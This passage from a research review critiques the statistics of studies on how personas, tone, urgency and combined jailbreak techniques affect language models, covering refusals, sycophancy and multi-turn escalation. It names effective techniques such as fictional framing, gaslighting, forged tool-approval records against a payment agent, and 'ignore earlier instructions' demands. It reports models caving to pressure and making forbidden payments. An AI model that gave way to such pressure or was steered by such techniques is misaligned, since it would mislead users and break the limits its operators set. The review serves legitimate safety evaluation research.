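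The significance tests in the paper don't help to choose between these readings. Its strongest result for GPT-4o compares moderate urgency alone, at 87.8%, with JSON plus a generic persona and no urgency, at 75.0%. Those prompts differ in all three factors, so the comparison can't show whether the effects add up. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper compares the best single-pressure prompt with the worst triple-pressure prompt, a pair chosen after the scores were known. The fairer comparison, between JSON alone and the same JSON prompt with an expert persona and moderate urgency, gives p = 0.076. A test of the interaction would have to include the plain prompt and all the single-pressure prompts, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the interaction.

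The possible crossover in GPT-4o-mini's scores depended on the persona helping by itself, but the published predictions imply that the expert persona alone lowered the score to about 71.3% and the generic one to about 70.1%. JSON is a better candidate for a crossover. Adding it to the plain prompt raised the score by 5.5 points, but the factor averages imply that it lowered the score by about 3.7 points in the eight settings with a persona, urgency or both. Using the estimate of 77.2% as the plain score would shrink the gain to 2.1 points, which could easily be noise.

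Jadhav and colleagues also recommend XML over JSON because combinations that use XML fall less far below their predicted scores. That is true for GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-4o, whose XML combinations fall 7.3 points short on average, compared with 1.1 for JSON. XML still scored higher than JSON in every matching pair of combinations in both models, which is a better reason for a developer who wants working code to choose it.

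Ceilings affect these models unevenly. For GPT-4o-mini's worst combination, adding log-odds predicts 84.9% and simple addition predicts 85.4%, so the choice of scale makes little difference there. For GPT-4o, several XML predictions reach 94.5%, although its best score in any cell was 87.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% with the plain prompt and never above 90.9%, so some of its apparent resilience may only reflect how little gain a combination could lose. The reasoning model o3-mini is the extreme case. It solved 59.8% of problems with the plain prompt, and single additions raised that by 20 to 30 points, so adding three such gains predicts far more than 100%. The paper sensibly leaves it out of the interaction analysis.

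All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the benchmark consists of short functions that newer models mostly solve. The effect sizes probably won't carry over to other models, although the arithmetic problem with the baseline will apply to any model.

### Personas under bullying

Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025) ran the largest experiment on tone and role together, in *Bullying the Machine*. They gave open models a personality by listing traits, such as being quarrelsome or careless, and had a second model press them for harmful information over five rounds. The attacking model used one of nine bullying tactics or just repeated the request. Eleven personas, including an unmodified one, and these ten approaches made 110 combinations. Each combination was tested three times on 50 harmful requests, for a total of 16,500 conversations per model.

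Most of the paper's results are averages over one factor. Personas low in agreeableness or conscientiousness failed more often on average, and gaslighting, passive aggression and mockery were the most effective tactics. A smaller follow-up on 520 requests reports individual cells for mockery and two of the personas. The table uses the persona with lowered agreeableness, and its last two columns come from simple addition of the published rates.

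| Model | Neither | Persona alone | Mockery alone | Both | Prediction by addition | Deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 11.4% | 43.1% | 54.2% | 52.3% | +1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 23.5% | 46.7% | −23.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41.0% | 39.8% | 7.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.4% | 3.3% | 53.1% | 43.7% | 56.0% | −12.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 49.0% | 4.2% | 50.8% | 56.2% | 6.0% | +50.2 |

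The most striking pattern was in Gemma 3, where a quarrelsome persona almost eliminated unsafe replies when the attacker only repeated the request, but gave no protection under mockery. Additive, independent-action and log-odds models all predict a combined unsafe rate below 8%. The observed rate was 56.2%, so the two pressures compounded by all three measures. A developer who tested this persona only against persistent but polite attackers would have concluded that it improved safety. In Mistral, the persona increased unsafe replies under plain repetition and somewhat reduced them under mockery.

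Whether Llama's result is higher or lower than predicted depends on the baseline. Its 54.2% is slightly above the 52.3% that the additive baseline predicts and well below the 81.7% that the log-odds baseline predicts. The log-odds prediction is uncertain, though, because there were only 11 failures among the 520 plain conversations.

These deviations are large, but the design leaves some doubt about what produced them. The attacker was a live model that adapted its insults to the replies it received, so a quarrelsome victim and a neutral one did not face the same text. A stricter factorial design would keep the mockery fixed while changing the persona. The safety classifier also flagged several kinds of unsafe language, including hate speech, so it might have flagged a rude persona for being rude rather than for giving harmful help. Mistral's rates under plain repetition are possible with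 300 conversations but not with 520, so its comparison may not use the same requests throughout. Each cell in this follow-up comes from a single run. I trust the sign of Gemma's result but not the exact size of any deviation in the table.

Two 2026 experiments cross an assigned role with the manner or circumstances of the conversation in less hostile settings. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tested emotional support from models told to act like a friend or a therapist. Compared with no persona, the friend persona endorsed the user's view 0.21 standard deviations more, and the therapist persona 0.10 less. The gap between the two personas was 0.19 standard deviations larger when users were venting than when they were asking for advice, a sizeable interaction compared with the overall gap of 0.31. A friend persona tested only on requests for advice would look safer than it is for people who are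 upset.

The other, *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), crossed three personas with two levels of urgency and two languages, English and Korean, with 36 runs in each cell. Reaching a deal isn't a failure in itself, but the results illustrate the ceiling problem. In English, strong urgency raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 11% to 39% for the neutral persona and from 14% to 54% for the headstrong one. The cooperative persona went from 100% to 97%, so it appears immune to urgency on deal rates alone, but its rate was already too high to rise.

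The prices suggest that urgency still affected the cooperative persona's negotiations. The average normalised price in its deals fell under urgency from 0.94 to 0.75 in English and from 0.70 to 0.43 in Korean. The outcome that was already at 100% couldn't show this effect. Adding a second, more graded outcome is an easy way to avoid mistaking a ceiling effect for resilience. The price comparison works less well for the neutral persona, because only four of its English negotiations without urgency ended in a deal.

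Urgency also seemed to have a stronger effect in Korean, where it raised the neutral persona's deal rate from 50% to 97%, a rise 19 points larger than in English. But with 36 runs per cell, this difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so a larger experiment could easily show no interaction with language.

### How the task changes the effect of pressure

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested many more combinations of task and pressure on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions, and then the user pushed a wrong answer or a chosen opinion three times. Of the thirteen conditions, one added nothing before each push, eight added a sentence with a bad argument, such as a false claim of authority, and four added an emotional one. The study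 graded 103,939 replies, including those from two repeats with reasoning at maximum.

The main outcome was adoption, the share of conversations in which the model endorsed the pushed answer at the end but not at the start. Adoption was 1.3% for easily checked facts, 29.7% for hard logic puzzles and 77.0% for personal choices such as whether to have a warm bath or go for a walk. To compare the factors, Yang and colleagues used McFadden's R², which measures how much better a logistic model fits the data than one that predicts the same rate for every conversation. The full model reached 0.523. Removing a factor and all its interactions lowered R² by 0.485 for the task, 0.139 for the language model and 0.009 for the type of pressure. These reductions add up to more than 0.523 because an interaction between two factors is removed when either factor is dropped.

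The last figure includes the interactions of pressure with task and with model, so those can't be large on this measure either. But the regression groups the thirteen conditions into plain, fallacious and emotional, and effects in opposite directions cancel within a group. Adoption was 15.0% with plain repetition, 17.4% when the user claimed that everyone agreed, and 9.1% when the user presented agreement as the only alternative to not caring. The study also had no condition without pushing, so it shows that an extra sentence adds little to repeated insistence, not that pressure in general has little effect.

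The task explains such a large share of the variation partly because the questions differ so much, from naming the capital of France to choosing between a bath and a walk. The other factors would explain more in a benchmark made up entirely of hard puzzles.

One condition combines two arguments, authority and the false dilemma, which creates a two-by-two experiment within the larger one. Adoption was 15.0% with neither argument, 15.9% with authority, 9.1% with the false dilemma and 11.7% with both, so adding the false dilemma to a claim of authority reduced adoption. Assuming no interaction, addition, independent action and log-odds all predict about 10% with both. The observed 11.7% is within sampling error of that, so there is no sign that the two arguments interact.

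The interactions between task and model are much larger. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the pushed position on contested policy in 2.3% of conversations and asserted invented values for unknowable quantities in 35.6%. The rates for Qwen3.5-397B were 21.4% and 0.0%, so which of the two models yields more easily depends on the task.

To isolate the effect of difficulty, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about the same puzzle. In one, a single clue refuted the user's answer, while the other required combining at least four clues. Every model adopted the user's answer more often on the harder question, by 7 to 43 percentage points. On hard puzzles, models adopted it 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. Most of the apparent weakness under pressure therefore came from models having no answer of their own. More reasoning helps against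 pressure mainly when the question has an answer that can be worked out. With maximum reasoning, adoption on hard puzzles fell to zero from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On personal choices, the same change lowered Claude's rate from 44.2% to 25.2% and left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%.

The conversations had no system prompt, so the experiment does not test whether a role would change these results. It gives one hint that the effect of tone can depend on what came before. When the user's first push was joyful, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed their personal choice in 85% of conversations, but this fell to 30% after the user turned to despair. When every push was despairing, the rate at the same point was 72%.

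The interaction between task and wording is sharper in data analysis. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a language model to interpret summaries of study results. They worded the request neutrally, stressed honesty, told the model to look only for flaws, or told it to look for any sign of significance. Each summary showed a real effect, a misleading effect caused by a confounding variable, a well-supported null result, or a null result from too little data. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and a judge model recorded how often the report's factual conclusion was wrong.

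| Data | Neutral request | Look only for flaws | Look for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Confounded result | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Well-supported null | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Null from too little data | 3% | 70% | 100% |

Looking for flaws caused far more errors than looking for significance when the effect was real, and fewer when the data were too thin. Rescaling the results cannot remove this reversal. In the last cell, the model mostly refused to claim a positive finding, as it should have, but overstated the evidence that there was no effect.

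Balani and Panda support their claim of non-additivity with a chi-square test on all 16 cells, but that test would also be significant if the effects of the two factors added up. The pattern in the table is better evidence, though it rests on repeated runs of one summary for each kind of data, so the 0% for confounded data might be specific to that summary. The judge's labels also call for caution, because in the cell with 97% factual errors, the judge marked 100% of replies as having shifted "only" in tone, although its instructions reserved that label for replies whose conclusion was essentially correct.

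The user's character can also be a factor. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) crosses five subject areas, seven triggers for agreement, two levels of stakes and three levels of the user's openness to hearing a different view, for 210 cells. Openness was the strongest predictor of how severely models flattered or gave way, and inappropriate agreement generally fell as openness rose.

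### What tests of wording alone leave out

Larger studies vary wording without combining the variations. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, using 21 ways of stating an opinion. Presenting a wrong answer as shared by the user and the model cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Framings that varied the user's expertise, authority over the model or social pressure differed from one another by at most 2 points. However, the shared framing uses the question "What do we think the answer is?", which a model could take literally and answer by repeating the opinion just attributed to "we".

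Seo and colleagues attribute their weak results for authority partly to using questions with one checkable answer, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the task matters. But Seo and colleagues tested each framing alone, so we can't tell from their data whether a confident expert is more persuasive than the separate effects of confidence and expertise would predict.

*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tested 16 models on harmful requests rewritten in 11 styles, from angry to compassionate. Some rewrites used fixed templates, and others were written more freely by another model. For Llama 3.3 70B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reported attack success rate rose from 10.5% with the original wording to 23.5% with templates and 63.0% with free rewrites. The effect of tone evidently depends on how it is written, so an experiment that represents "hostile" with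 a single sentence may misjudge that effect.

Those headline rates appear to count a request as successful if any of the 11 styles worked, which gives the styled requests 11 attempts and the original only one. Individual styles succeeded far less often. On HarmBench, averaged over models, curiosity succeeded 13.8% of the time and anger 4.4%, compared with 10.4% for the original requests. On that comparison, an angry tone made models less likely to comply. Panda and Rai did not cross the styles with an assigned role, so it is still unknown whether anger would have the same effect on a model playing a character.

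## Jailbreak techniques used together

People who write jailbreaks combined techniques for years before anyone checked whether combining them helped. GPTFUZZER, a program from 2023, chained rewrites from a pool of templates, and in 2024 the Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming projects recombined known tactics to make attacks more varied. These projects mostly evaluated the finished prompt, so they showed that a combination could work but not how much each part contributed.

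*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of techniques with the same techniques used alone. The study tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 techniques on 520 harmful requests and three models: DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Some techniques disguise the request by translating, encoding or scrambling it. Others set it in a story or give the model a role. Several argue with the model, either by asserting something false (gaslighting) or by using fallacious reasoning (cognitive hacking).

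A language model applied each technique by rewriting the request. For a pair, the second rewrite started from the output of the first, so the second technique could weaken or erase the first. In most of the factorial experiments on tone and role, by contrast, a script inserted each pressure unchanged.

### Two tests for a pair

Each pair of techniques had to pass two tests, completeness and validity. Completeness required the final prompt to contain recognisable traces of both techniques. Classifiers checked for these traces and were right about 92% of the time on 266 hand-labelled prompts. Validity required the pair to have a higher attack success rate than either technique alone. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier judged the reply unsafe and another judged that it met the original request.

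Many pairs failed on completeness, and order mattered a lot. When scrambling was applied first, most pairs produced no prompts with both techniques intact, probably because the second rewriter either cleaned up the scrambled text or lost its meaning. When gaslighting, which changes the argument but not the spelling, was one of the pair, both techniques stayed intact in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average.

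Bugnot and colleagues also paired a demand to ignore earlier instructions with scrambling, translation, encoding or paraphrasing. They call this demand prompt injection, although it comes from the user rather than from retrieved material. On average, both techniques remained intact in 338 of the combined prompts, but only 0.76% of those attacks succeeded.

The researchers dropped every pair whose number of complete prompts was below the median for that model (134 for DeepSeek), to avoid judging pairs on a handful of prompts. Depending on the model, about 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) passed both tests. These percentages count the dropped half as failures, though the researchers never tested those pairs for validity. Among the pairs they tested, the pass rate was roughly 10% to 28%.

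No pair of techniques worked better than either technique alone on all three models. For example, adding worked examples of compliance after gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation produced successful pairs on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

### Fictional framing works best alone

One technique was far stronger than the rest.

| Model | Fictional framing alone | Average of the other 11 techniques alone |
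|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 63.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.6% | 3.4% |

When fictional framing followed a weaker technique such as gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation, the pair succeeded more often than the weaker technique alone, but consistently less often than fictional framing alone. The reverse order generally succeeded even less often.

Whether combining gaslighting with fictional framing looks like an improvement depends on which of the two techniques the combination is compared with. Bugnot and colleagues mark gaslighting followed by fictional framing as a gain on all three models in one of their tables. That fits their other results only if the table measures the gain over gaslighting alone. Compared with fictional framing alone, adding gaslighting would have made the attack less effective.

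These results are good evidence of interference. On DeepSeek, gaslighting alone succeeded 16.3% of the time and fictional framing alone 63.1%. If direct requests almost never succeed, as the researchers assume, the pair should succeed 69.1% of the time under independent action and 79.4% under simple addition. A combined rate below 63.1% is lower than both predictions and lower than the rate for fictional framing alone, which is the lowest baseline.

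The cause of the interference is less clear. The target model may recognise a harmful request more easily when the story also contains an implausible claim about ethics, or the second rewriter may have produced a weaker story. The completeness test can't distinguish these explanations because it checks whether a technique is present, not how strong it is. A fairer test of the target model would keep the story fixed and add the gaslighting as a separate sentence.

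### Weak points in the comparison

Passing the validity test is less informative than failing it, because a pair can pass even when its two techniques interfere with each other. On DeepSeek, gaslighting succeeded 16.3% of the time and cognitive hacking 14.4%, so the pair should succeed about 28% of the time if the two acted independently. If the pair reached only 20%, it would still pass, so the 5% to 14% that passed may include some pairs with interference.

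Bugnot and colleagues also calculated the success rates on different sets of requests. They used all 520 requests for each single technique, but only the requests where both techniques survived for each pair. Suppose a pair that includes gaslighting survives on 134 requests, and gaslighting alone succeeds on 40 of them, or 30%. If the pair succeeds on 25% of the same requests, it has done worse than gaslighting, but the validity test would compare that 25% with gaslighting's overall 16.3% and record an improvement. If the surviving requests are harder than average, the bias could instead count against the pair. Calculating all three rates on the surviving requests would remove the bias.

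Survival also matters to an attacker. If a pair of techniques survives on 134 of 520 requests and succeeds on half of those, it succeeds on 67 requests, or 13% of the total. That is less than gaslighting achieves alone, unless the incomplete prompts also work.

When two techniques rarely succeed alone, their combination can very easily pass the test by luck. On DeepSeek, scrambling and the demand to ignore instructions each succeeded on two of 520 requests (0.4%). If a pair of them had 134 complete prompts, a single success would be enough to beat both rates. The test only checks whether the pair's success rate is higher than each technique's own, with no allowance for sampling error, so a few of the passing pairs could be noise.

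The researchers deliberately chose three old target models, because newer safeguards might have blocked the weaker techniques completely and left nothing to compare. They also combined at most two techniques and never let the attacker learn from a refusal. Their low pass rate applies to chaining techniques without adjusting to refusals, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

### Choosing combinations instead of enumerating them

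Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested combinations of 67 techniques on seven commercial models available in July 2026. Each combination has one core strategy that carries the harmful request, plus additions such as a persona or a false appeal to authority, and may also include one transformation of the text and a scripted follow-up. The researchers never chained transformations, because doing so often produces prompts that the model cannot parse. This is consistent with the poor results of pairs that began with scrambling.

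There are more than 100 million valid combinations of techniques. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer specified by hand. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations |
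|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, fewer than one in 50 random combinations were universal, compared with almost half of the expert's combinations. Each result is accurate for the combinations tested, but combining techniques would seem mostly useless from the random result alone and alarmingly effective from the expert's alone.

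The expert's advantage doesn't require compounding, because choosing techniques that each raise the success rate on average would produce strong combinations even if the effects only added up. The random combinations varied each technique independently, so Timm and colleagues could estimate each one's main effect, the average difference in success rate with and without it. The five techniques that the expert favoured most all had positive main effects, while five that the expert left out had main effects that were negative or close to zero. The success rates of the expert and random combinations also followed a similar pattern across models and areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

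The lack of successes against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random trials is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 universal combinations out of 10⁸. The researchers also excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models.

In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined jailbreak techniques to attack models that accept both text and images. They sorted 30 techniques into six groups according to whether they alter the structure, meaning or symbols of the text or the image. A language model picks one technique from each group, and other models then produce the text and the image. The system makes up to ten attempts per request. Against GPT-5, it succeeded on 97.7% of 350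 requests.

A smaller experiment on 50 requests about illegal activities compared ways of choosing techniques. The last column below shows successes per query, assuming that the published averages include the requests that never succeeded.

| Techniques | Success within ten queries | Average queries | Success per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 24% | 8.70 | 3% |
| Text only | 94% | 2.42 | 39% |
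| Text and image, chosen at random | 94% | 3.24 | 29% |
| Text and image, chosen by the planner | 100% | 1.90 | 53% |

After ten queries, random choice and the planner look almost equally good, since the gap between 94% and 100% is only three requests out of 50 and could easily be chance. Per query, though, the planner's choices worked nearly twice as often. Random combinations of text and image techniques also did worse per query than text techniques alone, so adding more techniques didn't make up for choosing them at random. The counts Zhao and colleagues give for individual techniques, from an unspecified set of runs on GPT-5, also imply a success rate of about 52% per attempt.

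This experiment includes all four conditions needed to test whether text and image techniques interact. Unmodified requests succeeded 8% of the time, apparently with one attempt each. Based on the per-query rates, addition predicts a 34% success rate for text and image together, independent action predicts 35%, and an additive log-odds model predicts 17%. The observed rate was 53%, higher than all three predictions and the rate for text alone.

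The techniques may have compounded because an image can help only after the text gets past GPT-5's outer filter. In the image-only condition, the text still stated the harmful request openly, and the researchers think the filter caught it. But the 8% rests on four successes. If the true rate for unmodified requests were zero, adding the separate effects would predict 42%, and the remaining gap of 11 points would be within sampling error. The planner also chose techniques to suit each request, so the text techniques may have differed between the combined and text-only conditions.

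The researchers also added techniques in stages. Success per query was 20% with structural techniques, 41% after they added techniques that change meaning, and 53% after they added symbol-level changes. They never tested the meaning-changing or symbol-level techniques alone, so these figures don't show whether the effects compound.

Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025), in *CoP*, gave an attacking language model seven rewriting principles and let it choose and combine them over up to 20 rounds, with feedback from a judge. Their system succeeded on 88.75% of 400 requests against GPT-4 Turbo and 78% against Gemini Pro 1.5. On samples of 50 requests, it succeeded on 60% against OpenAI's o1 and 38% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR, an older search method, reached 12% against o1 and 2% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

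It isn't clear how much of this success comes from combining techniques. Across six models, the most common successful strategy used only one technique, expanding the prompt with extra context, and accounted for 12% of successes. The most common combination, expansion plus an inserted phrase, accounted for 9.8%. These are shares of successes, not success rates, so expansion alone may rank first because the attacking model chose it most often.

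Successful attacks on Gemini took 1.36 queries on average, so at least 64% of them succeeded on the first query. In the published algorithm, the first query tests a rewritten version of the request before the attacker has combined any principles. If the average includes that query, most of the successes against Gemini came from the initial rewrite rather than from combining principles.

Search probably mattered more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where successes took 16 queries on average. If each round used one query and had the same chance of success, the average for successes within 20 rounds would be at most about 11 queries. The higher average suggests that feedback improved the prompts, but the evidence is weak because there were only 19 successes.

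### How a poor average becomes a high success rate

Bugnot and colleagues report the share of technique pairs that worked better than either technique alone, whereas Xiong and colleagues report the share of requests for which at least one jailbreak attempt succeeded. The same model can easily score low on the first measure and high on the second.

Suppose an attacker has 100 combinations of techniques. Ten of them work half the time and the other 90 work 1% of the time, so the average success rate is 5.9%. An attacker who makes ten attempts per request, picking a combination at random each time, succeeds on about 46% of requests. An attacker who first finds one of the ten good combinations and uses it for all ten attempts succeeds on 99.9%. The model and the combinations are the same in both cases, and none of these figures depends on whether the techniques compound.

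The chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to criticise studies that compare the best of many attempts by one method with a single attempt by another. In one published comparison, the winning method had 392 attempts per request and the other method had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success on each gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

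They also tested retries without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which also gave its jailbreaks about 50 attempts, reported 88% for the best of 17 methods and below 60% for many of the others. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% overstates the danger. Still, the result shows that a jailbreak's success rate after many attempts means little without the rate for repeating the unmodified request.

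The same problem affects the 8% success rate for unmodified requests in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. It is an average for one attempt, so it doesn't show how many requests would succeed if each were tried repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts at each request would succeed at least once for 57% of the requests, without any jailbreak technique. If the same four requests always succeeded and the other 46 never did, the figure after ten attempts would still be 8%.

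Chouldechova and colleagues found a real example of this. As they raised the randomness of Llama 2's replies, the average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and moved others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when an attacker can keep trying. Combining techniques could similarly leave the average unchanged, or even lower it, while giving a small chance of success to requests that previously had almost none. A study with one attempt per request, like the one on pairs, would probably miss this.

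To measure the effect of combining techniques, a search system's success rate has to be compared with those of two controls, the unmodified request and the best single technique, each given the same number of attempts. The judge also has to be equally accurate for all three conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that some jailbreaks confuse the target model into producing nonsense that automated judges mistake for harmful help. Heavily transformed prompts seem especially likely to do this.

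### Combinations that people choose

Human attackers combine techniques without a planner. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, for two hours each. The students had nine kinds of task, such as eliciting biased statements or extracting a secret word. The researchers labelled the techniques in all 1,364 conversations and found that most contained more than one technique.

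| Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 185 of 1,364 | 13.6% |
| No technique | 7 of 110 | 6.4% |
| Gradual escalation alone | 12 of 36 | 33.3% |
| Trigger phrases alone | 12 of 41 | 29.3% |
| Dictated opening combined with other techniques | 19 of 61 | 31.1% |
| Dictated opening with a harmless goal alongside the harmful one | 6 of 20 | 30.0% |

The last row shows the most effective pair that the researchers found. One technique adds an opening to the prompt or dictates how the reply must begin, and the other places a legitimate goal next to the harmful one. The pair succeeded 30% of the time, no more often than escalation or trigger phrases alone. It also did no better than the first technique combined with others. If the 61 conversations in the table include the pair's 20, the other 41 produced 13 successes, or 32%.

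With 20 conversations, though, the pair's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The reported rate is probably also too high, because the researchers singled out this pair for its results, and the best result among many small groups tends to be partly luck.

The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that the students chose their own techniques. A student who adds a second technique after the first has failed is working on a difficult request, which makes combinations look less effective than they are. Skilled students may also combine techniques more often and succeed more often for other reasons, which would make combinations look more effective than they are. The data in the table can't separate these effects.

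Differences between tasks also distort the comparison. Attempts at one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt, succeeded 48% of the time. If students used a technique with no effect half the time on that task and half the time on tasks with a 10% success rate, it would appear to succeed 29% of the time, about as often as the best pair. Giarrusso and colleagues excluded this task for that reason when ranking well-known ready-made combinations. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, which mix a fictional frame with conflicting instructions, then ranked first, with 7 successes in 22 conversations.

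Automated planners create the same bias. In the GPT-5 data from Zhao and colleagues, the planner chose metaphor more often than any other technique for changing the meaning of the text. Combinations that included metaphor succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 62% for those that presented the request as a case study. Metaphor may be the weaker technique, or the planner may have used it more often on harder requests. To find out, the researchers would have to assign techniques at random to the same requests, as Timm and colleagues did in their random set.

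Collections of proven attacks are even more selective. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. They range from single techniques to elaborate stacks, so skilled attackers evidently find some stacks worth building. But a collection like this leaves out the stacks they tried and abandoned, so nobody can use it to calculate how often stacking works.

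## Escalation over a conversation

The students in Giarrusso and colleagues' study who relied on gradual escalation alone succeeded in a third of their conversations. Several things change at once over a conversation, so this result doesn't show that the gradual approach caused the successes. Suppose the patient pupil gets the full solution from the maths tutor on the fifth turn. By then the requests have become stronger, the pupil has made five attempts, the context is longer, and the tutor has already written out several steps. Any of these could explain the tutor's failure, so each needs its own control.

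| What changes over the conversation | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Stronger requests | A conversation of the same length in which the user repeats one request at constant strength |
| More attempts | The same number of single-turn attempts, each in a new conversation |
| Longer context | Harmless conversation of the same length before the final request |
| The model's earlier concessions | The same user messages, with neutral text in place of the model's earlier replies |

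### More turns mean more attempts

Suppose a harmful request succeeds 10% of the time in a single turn. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If a five-turn attack that counts success at any turn also succeeds 41% of the time, the increase is no evidence of escalation, because five separate single-turn attempts could have done as well. A 60% success rate would show that something besides the number of attempts had helped.

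The success rate with real retries may be below 41%, since some requests succeed far more easily than others. The single-attempt average gives only an upper limit, so evaluators need to run the retries.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% in one turn and 86% over five, and attributes the increase to gradual steering that adapts to the model's replies. Five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Retries without steering could therefore have reached anything from 35% to 88%, so the comparison can't show whether the steering helped.

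Another way to equalise attempts is to score only the last turn. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that this measures the risk from one attack, whereas counting any successful turn gives the attacker several chances. But if the attacker can stop at the first success, that turn becomes the last one, so the attacker still gets several chances. Fixing the number of turns in advance prevents this, but the score then misses harmful replies from earlier in the conversation.

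Evaluators who compare multi-turn attacks with retries also need to specify how the retries vary. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), 100 single-turn attempts against a defended Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate from 4.7% to 67.0% with one kind of variation between attempts, but by only 3 points with small changes to individual characters. A multi-turn attack could look far better than retries or no better, depending on which kind of variation the evaluator chose.

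*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by limiting multi-turn attacks to five turns and giving single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target model. One of the single-turn methods also adapts by rewriting its prompt after each refusal, but the target never sees the earlier attempts. Any remaining advantage of the multi-turn attack is therefore more likely to come from the conversation's effect on the target.

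Multi-turn attacks have sometimes had only a small advantage over single-turn attacks that were allowed more text. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to manipulate another, either in a single message with a larger text budget or over up to three turns. Peak success on the hardest tasks was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with several turns. The attacker settled on similarly short prompts in both cases, which suggests that it was finding a weak spot in the target rather than escalating gradually.

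Multi-turn attacks also differ from one another in how much they depend on extra attempts. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five of them under an ample budget of up to 50 exchanges with the target and a limited one of at most 10, with no restarts. They also checked how often three automated judges agreed that an attack had succeeded. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Attack | Ample budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, all three judges |
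|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door both rely on gradual steps, and neither lost much effectiveness when the budget shrank. However, most of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success depended on a lenient judge. Crescendo rose from last place to second once the conditions were equal. The comparison shows which conversations work best, but it includes no single-turn attack, so it can't show whether a conversation is necessary.

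### Removing the earlier turns

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) directly tests the effect of earlier turns by replaying attacks on 14 recent models, once with the attacker's final message alone and once with the full sequence. People wrote the 4,371 attacks, which include single messages and conversations, to trick a payment agent in a public contest with cash prizes. Uchibeke's company makes a payment check that the study also evaluates, but the figures below come from models running without it.

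At the levels where the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients, the final message alone produced 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 runs, and the full sequence produced 130 in 37,518. In this contest, the content of the earlier messages mattered much more than their number. A single technique, in which the attacker included a forged record of a verification tool approving the recipient, accounts for 111 of the 130. The other attacks went from 9 forbidden payments to 19, and some of that increase could have occurred because a full sequence gives the model more chances to pay.

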